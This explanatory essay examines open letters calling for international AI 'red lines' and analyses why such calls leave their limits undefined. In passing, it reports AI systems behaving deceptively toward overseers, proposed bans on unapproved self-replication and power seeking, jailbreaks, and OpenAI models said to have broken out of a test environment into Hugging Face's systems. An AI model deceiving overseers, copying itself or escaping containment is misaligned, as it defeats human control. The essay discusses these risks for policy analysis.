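# Calls for AI agreements that leave the limits undefined

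## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter in which scientists, former presidents and other public figures urge governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on "red lines", meaning things that artificial intelligence must never do and that nobody may do with it. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the letter at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, and more than 300 people have now signed it. Oddly for a policy proposal, the letter names no red lines, and the organisers have declined to pick any. Other public statements on AI risk also call for an agreement between governments without saying what should be in it, but the Global Call is the clearest example.

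### Letters, declarations and treaties

An open letter is a letter published for anyone to read. It has no legal force, so any influence it has comes from its signatories. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) called this one a letter, while Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) also called it a petition. Semafor's headline slightly overstates the signatories' standing, since the presidents and the prime minister on the list had all left office. No government has signed.

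The signatories want governments to reach an "international agreement", which could be anything from a political declaration to a treaty. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* describes a declaration as a generally non-binding written text that sets out international principles. It may have political or moral force, but states do not ratify it, meaning that they do not formally consent to be bound by it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty must be in writing and governed by international law. Its parties must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, and they must intend to create legal rights and duties.

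An international document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a list of aspirations. The word "agreement" is even less specific. Lawyers use it as a title for particular, rather technical instruments, but in its general sense it covers, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, "the widest range of international instruments", binding and otherwise.

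This difference still matters for AI. When the letter came out, the three AI summits organised by Britain, South Korea and France had produced only non-binding pledges, according to PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). Governments have kept writing declarations since, including the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

### The text, sentence by sentence

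The letter is eight sentences long and has fewer than 200 words. In the first sentence, the signatories acknowledge that AI has immense potential for human wellbeing but warn that its present course poses "unprecedented dangers."

The second sentence lists the dangers. AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", and in doing so could worsen engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, the large-scale manipulation of people (including children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. These worries are very different, and the sentence does not rank them. Someone who worries about a laboratory-made virus may have no view on unemployment. The list does not mention human extinction, which many AI researchers worry about. One of the organisers explained under the launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red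 Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, that they left the word out on purpose.

Sentences three and four are about control. The signatories write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, yet people keep giving these systems more freedom to act and decide. (The organisers cite a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues on this point in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the campaign's site.) The signatories then warn that many experts, "including those at the forefront of development", expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. They give no probability and describe no mechanism. Readers can accept that this trend exists while disagreeing about where it ends.

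In the fifth sentence, the signatories call for decisive action before the "window for meaningful intervention closes". They first mention red lines in the sixth, where they say that an agreement on "clear and verifiable" lines is necessary to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". A line is verifiable if an outsider could check whether somebody had crossed it, which excludes many principles that sound good.

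According to the seventh sentence, the red lines should build on and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, so that "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". These providers are mainly the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A threshold is the measurable point at which a limit counts as crossed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks. The thresholds are to be "shared" because, as *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* complains, nothing stops a company from setting its own too high or never setting one, and more careful companies then lose ground to the others.

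In the eighth sentence, the signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The eight sentences contain neither "treaty" nor "binding", and people around the campaign have described the agreement in different ways. In the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers warned of what would follow "without binding international rules", and PBS reported that the group wanted a binding agreement. But *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explanatory essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says the campaign is asking for an "international political agreement", which sounds much more like a declaration. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer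 scientist who backs the campaign, told reporters that diplomats could draw up a framework convention, a treaty that sets general objectives and leaves specific obligations to later protocols. Such a treaty would be binding but would require fairly little when first signed.

The date has its own ambiguity. The organisers chose 2026, according to the FAQ, because delay shrinks the technical and political room for action. They point to forecasts, which they credit to a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, that AI systems might learn to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median guess of 2027. Yet the path they sketch in the same FAQ does not arrive at enforceable limits by December 2026. A group of willing countries would raise the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS; states would endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February; a UN meeting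 in Geneva in July would define lines in an outcome document. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution that welcomed the lines and invited negotiations, or a group of ministers would issue a joint statement opening negotiations on a treaty. So the letter asks for working limits with enforcement by a date on which the organisers themselves hoped, at best, to see treaty talks begin. (How far governments actually got is a separate matter.)

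### Launch, organisers and signatories

Ressa announced the call at the high-level meeting for the UN's eightieth anniversary, a ceremony in the General Assembly Hall that the United Nations' *UN marks 80th anniversary of its founding* (2025) describes as an event of "music, memories and messages of peace". The timing was good because world leaders were arriving in New York for the annual debate, and the Assembly had voted only a month earlier to create two AI bodies, a forum for governments and a scientific panel. By July 2026, Ressa and another signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chaired that panel, according to UN Geneva's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

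Three groups organised the letter, with another twenty as partners. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which started it, is a non-profit in Paris that does technical research and advises on policy. The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014, advises policymakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded, is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CeSIA and The Future Society now run the campaign. The letter took longer than some of the CeSIA team had expected; they had thought they could finish it within ten days of the French AI summit in February 2025.

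At launch, the organisers counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as supporters. The individuals included nine former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. Ten Nobel laureates also signed, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as did the writers Yuval Noah Harari and Stephen Fry. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders in call* (Armangau, 2025) gave the most prominence to serving European politicians, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

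The campaign's site now lists more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The last figure is not comparable with the ten at launch, which covered only Nobel laureates. It also seems generous. Judging by the signatories displayed, the count reaches 15 only if it includes three people connected to a Peace Prize through an organisation: a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog and two scientists from the UN's climate panel.

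The individual signatories from industry include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, who is in charge of information security at Anthropic. None of those three companies signed as an organisation. The organisations that did sign include the Chinese developer Z.ai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. It seems unlikely that these groups could draft a list of prohibitions together.

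### Where the examples are

The organisers explain what a red line might look like in the FAQ, not in the letter. They define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and give ten examples. Six concern uses: AI in command of nuclear weapons, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, systems that pass themselves off as human, harm to children, and mass persuasion beyond the level of human experts. The other four concern behaviours: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or self-improvement without human authorisation, and any system that people could not switch off immediately after losing control of it.

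A disclaimer directly above the examples says that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that their definition "will have to be the result of scientific-diplomatic dialogues". The first phrase is a bit vague, but in practice it means that signing the letter did not commit anyone to a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to a further note, the FAQ may not match every signatory's views. The launch post on LessWrong has the same wording, so the disclaimer was there from the start. Still, the organisers introduce their ten examples as boundaries that "can command broad international consensus", which comes close to a recommendation.

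News coverage left out most of this. AFP repeated several of the examples, starting with nuclear arsenals and autonomous weapons, but it explained red lines as internationally agreed bans on uses of AI, which leaves out half of the definition.

A use limit restricts what people may do with an AI system, while a behaviour limit restricts what the system itself may do, whoever gives the instructions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD site, illustrates a use limit with mass surveillance in public spaces. Under such a limit, nobody could deploy an AI system for that purpose, even if it were able to watch a crowd and pick out faces. The essay's example of a behaviour limit is an AI agent that must never track the neighbours' movements or monitor the street, even when its owner tells it to for home security. The agent would also have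 to resist "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Use limits and behaviour limits would be enforced differently. A state can enforce a use limit much as it enforces other laws, by finding the offender and imposing a penalty. For a behaviour limit, the essay would require the developer to prove beforehand that the system will comply, as with a nuclear plant. It acknowledges that many developers of today's large language models "probably ... cannot" prove that their systems will stay inside a given line.

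The FAQ does not always sort its examples cleanly. It lists its cyber example under behaviours, but that example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of attack software, and releasing software is something people do.

Someone has to define a red line before anyone can prove compliance with it. The essay proposes marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This looks manageable for self-replication, because a system either copies itself without approval or it doesn't. It is much harder for "power-seeking", because a model that asks for more computing time to finish a harmless job is, in some sense, gaining power. The essay assigns this work to policymakers, regulators and experts. The Global Call's organisers leave it to their scientific-diplomatic dialogues, and the letter contains none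 of it.

A year later, three months before the deadline, two of the three organisers supported a specific limit, though the 2025 letter remains unchanged. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA and The Future Society joined other groups in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely.

Gizmodo covered the launch under the headline *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The joke reflects a serious objection, that people can nearly always agree that somebody should forbid something, even when they cannot agree on what to forbid. The organisers argue in their FAQ, however, that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rival governments want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. It is unclear whether a call of this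 kind can keep its broad support and still guide what governments do, or whether it mainly postpones the choices that would divide its signatories.

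## What makes a demand procedural

The Global Call is a procedural demand. Its signatories ask governments to finish a process, in this case reaching an agreement, without specifying the result. A substantive demand is a request for a stated rule or action, such as residents asking their town council to ban dogs from the playground. If the residents instead ask the council to adopt a policy on dogs by June, the demand is procedural, and people who want more room for dogs can sign it alongside people who want less.

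### Six things a request can fix

Anyone who asks for a rule can specify up to six things:

- the addressee, meaning whoever is supposed to act;
- the instrument, such as a law, a treaty or a voluntary promise;
- the prohibited content, meaning what people or AI systems may no longer do;
- the threshold at which somebody has crossed the limit;
- enforcement, meaning how others would detect a breach and what would follow;
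- the date by which the rule should exist.

The residents could fix all six by asking the council to pass a by-law by June that bans dogs inside the playground fence, with a fine for owners who ignore it.

A demand is procedural if it does not say what should be prohibited. The residents' demand to keep dogs out of the playground would still be clear without the fine and the deadline, but if they kept those and left out the dogs and the playground, they would be asking for a by-law without saying what it should ban. Counting how many of the six items a statement specifies therefore doesn't help, because the Global Call, which has an addressee, a date and a mention of enforcement, would score higher than some outright bans.

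Every rule leaves some cases unclear, so whether a demand sets limits is a matter of degree. A workable test is whether an outsider could name at least one act that the proposed rule would clearly forbid.

Some statements are barely demands, or not demands at all. The signatories of a bare warning describe a danger without asking anyone to do anything in particular, so no event would count as granting their request. In mixed cases, the signatories state a rule but leave its start or end to some process, which makes it a substantive demand with procedural conditions.

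### Five statements compared

The best-known bare warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its single sentence states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", meaning that people who worry about severe AI risks also know that many others do. A government could respond with a speech, a research budget or a treaty, and nobody could say whether it had complied.

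Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had made a substantive demand. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

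Nobody had defined "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, responded to this complaint by suggesting the total computation used to train a model as a proxy. The pause could apply above "some threshold", which the FAQ did not give. Elsewhere it described the letter as covering models "larger than GPT-4", though size is a different measure. The letter still passes the clear-case test, because a company that used ten times GPT-4's computation to train a new model during the pause would obviously have broken it.

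The pause letter also contained a procedural demand. It called on labs and independent experts to write "shared safety protocols" during the six months that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories left the labs and experts to decide what the protocols would contain.

In March 2024, eighteen months before the Global Call, a group of scientists named red lines at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who all later signed the Global Call. The Global Call must therefore lack red lines for some reason other than its signatories having none in mind.

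IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. The first rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". None should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

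These are real prohibitions with imprecise limits. The line on self-copying is fairly clear, but "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" don't set measurable thresholds, and the deception line has the same problem because it refers back to the others. Most of the lines concern what a system is able to do, which a developer might test before release, while the line on power concerns actions the system takes.

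Constitutions often contain similar wording. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argued that agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" are crucial to making a constitution when people disagree sharply about larger questions. In the IDAIS line on power, the scientists similarly agreed on the subject and left the cases for later. The Global Call's signatories stopped before agreeing on the subjects.

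The IDAIS scientists also left some work for later. They wanted methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them, and they called their list non-exhaustive. But other people can reuse a named line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers should demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Nobody could cite the Global Call's letter this way, because it names no specific lines.

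The newest of the five statements, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

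| | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Pause letter, March 2023 | IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Global Call, September 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | None | "all AI labs"; governments as a fallback | Governments, regulators, developers and funders | "governments" | None |
| Instrument | None | Voluntary pause; failing that, "a moratorium" | "domestic registration"; "multilateral institutions and agreements" | "an international agreement" | "a prohibition" |
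| Prohibited content | None | Training of AI systems above a stated level | Unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception | "red lines", unnamed | "the development of superintelligence" |
| Threshold | None | "more powerful than GPT-4" | "unduly", "substantially", "serious" | "shared thresholds", unnamed | None in the demand; a rough definition in the preamble |
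| Enforcement | None | "public and verifiable" | Market access only for countries whose rules pass "an international audit" | "robust enforcement mechanisms" | None |
| Date | None | "immediately", for "at least 6 months" | "immediately" for registration; none for the lines | "by the end of 2026" | No start date; two conditions for ending |
| Kind of demand | Bare warning | Substantive, with a procedural part | Substantive, with vague thresholds | Procedural | Substantive, with procedural conditions |

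### A ban with an open end

The Statement on Superintelligence is a hard case because the end of its prohibition depends on a process. The signatories do not say who would certify a scientific consensus, how broad it must be, or how much support counts as strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, reports a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement sets no figure that a future poll would have to reach.

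One way to tell whether a demand is procedural is to consider what would happen if the process stalled. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would stay in place if scientists never reached a consensus, whereas a call for governments to agree on red lines would produce none if they never agreed. The Statement's demand is therefore substantive, with procedural conditions, because it specifies the rule but leaves others to decide when it ends.

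Not all of its supporters describe it as a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed it, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz placed it between the institute's pause letter and the one-sentence warning. He also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who signed it as common sense and said it was not a detailed policy proposal.

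Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, thought this vagueness was the main problem. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about the statement hosted by Shapira, he argued to Tegmark, the institute's president, that a ban needs a law, that the law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover systems people want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, wrote better code and reasoned better about law than anyone alive, and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

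Whether the statement covers Ball's system depends on which of the institute's definitions applies. In the preamble, superintelligence can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, it outperforms them at "most cognitive tasks". Ball's system could easily meet the second definition, which is much less demanding, without meeting the first.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. A company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system met safety standards. He said that the builder of a nuclear reactor must similarly show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The company would have to wait until it could show that its system would not cause the overthrow of the US government. Ball said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark did not object to the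 label, and said that he had modelled the idea on how governments treat other technologies.

This kind of licensing regime still forbids something by default, so the demand stays substantive under Tegmark's reading. But the demand doesn't specify the instrument, since either a statutory ban or a licensing regime could satisfy its wording. Licensing also addresses only one of the two conditions. Experts can judge whether a system is controllable, but drug regulators don't assess whether the public wants a drug, and someone would still have to measure public buy-in.

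The conditions also lost the statement some goodwill. In another exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how research could continue under that rule. In the debate he explained that researchers must build large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe, which might leave the work to one officially sanctioned group. Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters included the clause as a compromise for people like Ball, was surprised. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet.

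Tegmark's better defence was that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. But the analogy shows how a substantive demand can work without a threshold. Campaigners could disagree about whether childhood ended at 12 or 14 and still agree that a six-year-old should not work in a mine.

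### Enforcement without content

The Global Call sounds stricter in some ways than the Statement on Superintelligence because it sets a deadline and demands enforcement. But unlike the Statement, it doesn't define the limit, and nobody can design enforcement without knowing what is to be enforced.

The Global Call's organisers suggest in their site's FAQ that an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could audit AI systems. Such auditors could check a behaviour limit, such as a ban on self-replication. They would be much less useful for enforcing a use limit, such as a ban on making child sexual abuse images, which is a job for the police. The organisers also write that any future treaty should rest on three pillars, including "a clear list of prohibitions".

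The phrase "robust enforcement mechanisms" rules out limits that nobody could enforce, but it does not specify what governments should forbid. The letter also fails the clear-case test. Perhaps the least controversial candidate is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. But this ban appears only among the examples in the FAQ.

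The date is firmer, because at the end of December 2026 anyone can check whether governments have reached an agreement on red lines. It will be harder to tell whether any agreement is the one a particular signatory wanted.

### Some limit, or one shared limit

Even unanimous support for a procedural demand is weak evidence that any particular agreement could pass. If everyone wants some limit, each person would accept at least one, but they may not all accept the same one.

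Suppose there are three groups of equal size. One accepts only a ban on autonomous weapons, another only a ban on mass surveillance, and the third only a ban on self-replicating AI. Each group would rather have no agreement than either of the other bans. If a pollster asks whether they want an international agreement on red lines, all three can say yes, each with its own ban in mind. But if they vote on each ban separately against having no agreement, every ban loses two to one.

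Whether all three groups should sign a call for talks depends on how they expect the talks to go. Say that a group gains 1 from its own ban, loses *d* from each ban it dislikes, and gets 0 if there is no agreement. If the talks are equally likely to produce any of the three bans, the group can expect

(1/3) × 1 − (2/3) × *d* = (1 − 2*d*)/3,

which is positive only when *d* is less than 1/2. A group that dislikes the other bans more than this should refuse to sign. If the talks run by consensus, however, every group can block what it dislikes, so it loses nothing by signing however large *d* is.

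The example has so far ignored that red lines can be combined. If gains and losses simply add up, an agreement containing all three bans is worth 1 − 2*d* to each group. If *d* is below 1/2, every group accepts this package. If *d* is above 1/2, every group rejects it, and at least one group blocks any smaller deal. All three can still sign the call, so the talks would open with unanimous support even though no agreement is possible.

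Something similar happened in Australia. A 1998 convention supported a republic in principle and, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 referendum reports statistics*, recommended putting one model to the voters, in which Parliament would appoint the president. The model lost in November 1999 by 54.9% to 45.1%. Yet *Elite division and voter confusion* (Higley and McAllister, 2002) analysed a survey in which only 24% of voters gave the monarchy as their first choice, while 55% wanted the people to elect a president and 21% wanted Parliament to appoint one. Republicans who voted No because they could not accept a president chosen by Parliament made up 22% of all voters, more than enough to change the result.

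The match is not exact, because a further 26% of voters preferred an elected president but compromised and voted Yes, which nobody in the three-group example would do. An elected president might have won, since it was the first choice of a majority. Higley and McAllister also blame voters' poor knowledge of the constitution and the tactics of politicians who opposed change. They found that attitudes to the link with Britain were the most consistent influence on voting, except among the republicans who voted No.

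The British House of Commons came closer to the pattern in March 2019, when MPs voted on eight options for Brexit and backed none. A customs union with the EU lost most narrowly, by 272 votes to 264, according to the BBC's *Speaker announces results of eight Brexit indicative votes*. The cabinet abstained, so a full vote might have gone differently.

The Global Call's organisers have some evidence of common ground. They report in their FAQ that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But people who raise the same topic can want quite different limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of the Athens Roundtable, covers all six areas and adds critical infrastructure and human rights. It includes specific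 red lines that gathered notable support, with the caution that they "do not represent full consensus among participants". These participants had come to a meeting about red lines, and a group of governments would probably agree on less.

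## How leaving the limits open widens support

The organisers of the Global Call left its limits open because they expected a named limit to drive signers away. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA told critics on LessWrong that putting a specific red line in the letter would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the wordings they considered would have done more harm than good.

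Of the reasons for leaving limits undefined, only the fear of losing signers is an argument for breadth, meaning the range of people and institutions with differing views who sign a statement. Doubt about how to word the limits is a separate problem, since three colleagues who agreed on everything could still be unsure how to define self-replication.

After some hesitation, the organisers also left out the word "extinction" to broaden support. According to Segerie, centring the message on it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which advisers and early signatories thought policymakers would find more concrete. In most of the worst scenarios, people lose control first, so someone who fears extinction can sign without giving up much. No milder phrase could replace the red lines in the same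 way, because a ban on autonomous weapons and a ban on self-replicating AI share no earlier step.

The case for an open text depends on four claims. People agree more about the dangers of AI than about the remedies. Naming a remedy therefore loses more signers than it gains. People will sign up to a process without knowing what limits it will produce. A broad, distinguished list of signers helps a campaign more than a clear request does.

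Segerie wrote that "many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions". Even the agreement on risks is only partial. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed the Global Call although he could not fully endorse its use of the word "soon" for when AI might far surpass human abilities. He also disagreed with the other signatories about what current models are doing. He signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks.

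If many signers are this tolerant, a named limit might have lost the organisers less support than Segerie feared. But signers can tolerate a loose forecast more easily than a ban. A former president won't have to defend the word "soon", but many people would ask about a ban on weapons that the president's own country builds.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released a statement that is even more open than the Global Call. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down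 together.

They ask only that the US government back international work on tools, some technical and some for governance, that would let people control how fast AI development proceeds once it is automated. They do not say what the tools are, who should control them or when to use them. Unlike the Global Call's signatories, they set no date.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise the statement. On the first day, akrolsmir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the signatures as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It lists 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller developers and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Nearly a quarter of the signers were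 anonymous.

The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, which neither had done for the Global Call. But most of their employees did not sign. Andrew Trask compared early signature counts with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. People who did not sign on the first day may have been busy, so these figures are weak evidence of opposition.

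The timing also helped. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the break-in caused widespread alarm inside the labs. Some people may have signed because of it and would have accepted stronger wording that week.

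On the first day, 70 signers left public comments, and they disagreed about whether anyone should slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

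Supporters also disagree about how a slowdown should work. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation now. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took "slow down" to mean moving more effort into safety research without doing less research overall.

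Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right thing to pace, and he hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Lauren Deason of Meta signed the request for tools but wrote that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development means. She supported international cooperation to define it.

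Like the three groups in the earlier example, these signers all want an agreement but not the same one. They have more in common than those groups, though, because an option to slow down is useful both to Gao, who would use it, and to Hadfield, who might never need it. They can build much of it together before deciding whether to use it. This works less well for Drago, who worries about the tools themselves and would need to know who controls them.

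Dean Ball is the clearest example of how an open request can win someone over. He had objected to the Statement on Superintelligence partly because a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. The new statement is at least as vague as the old one, but it would not turn a vague term into law. His new job may also have influenced his decision.

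### What the same words mean to different people

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years. He thought it was on the "Pareto frontier" between how much a letter says and who will sign it, meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing signers or gained signers without saying less. He praised them for asking for preparation instead of immediate action, choosing "pace" over words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and not spelling out the full threat to human existence.

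His claim is plausible but hard to check without knowing which wordings people refused to sign. The comments partly support it. Hadfield and Moore would probably have rejected a call to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. But Gao and Carroll would clearly have signed something stronger. The drafters gave up clarity that some signers wanted so that the others would sign too.

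Nate Soares thought the signers had given up too much. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He went through the statement clause by clause, objecting first to the opening, where the signers write that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes.

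Soares objected mainly to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would take it to mean today's problems, such as models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. He thought the signers meant the much worse risk that AI systems will copy and improve themselves until they crush humanity. He also argued that the phrases "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound solvable with ordinary techniques.

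Mowshowitz agreed that the wording about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right choice. He argued that people could first agree that security and oversight were necessary, and learn later that they were not enough.

Soares's account is a little too neat, because the signers were not all worried about the same thing. Gao was worried about a runaway "intelligence explosion", an anonymous Meta employee about cyberattacks on hospitals and schools, and Alex Zhao of OpenAI about an arms race with China. The signers were therefore not hiding one shared belief behind mild language, and many published their fears next to their names. But a government official who reads only the statement cannot tell which of these risks the tools should address.

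The ambiguity also weakens a benefit that signers expected. Schulman signed partly to create common knowledge, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". The signatures cannot show that all signers think this, because Hadfield signed and does not think a slowdown is needed. They still show that more than a thousand insiders want the option of slowing down.

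Soares proposed a replacement sentence saying that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this sentence but thought many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". What people will sign can change quickly, and by September 2026 lab chiefs were themselves calling for a slowdown. Soares was glad that the statement existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024".

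### Voting for a position nobody has stated

Voters face a similar choice when a candidate will not say exactly what they plan to do. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) surveyed 1,001 American adults. Each respondent chose a position on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a precise candidate, who took one of the seven positions, and a vague one, who covered three, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Half the respondents knew the candidates only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

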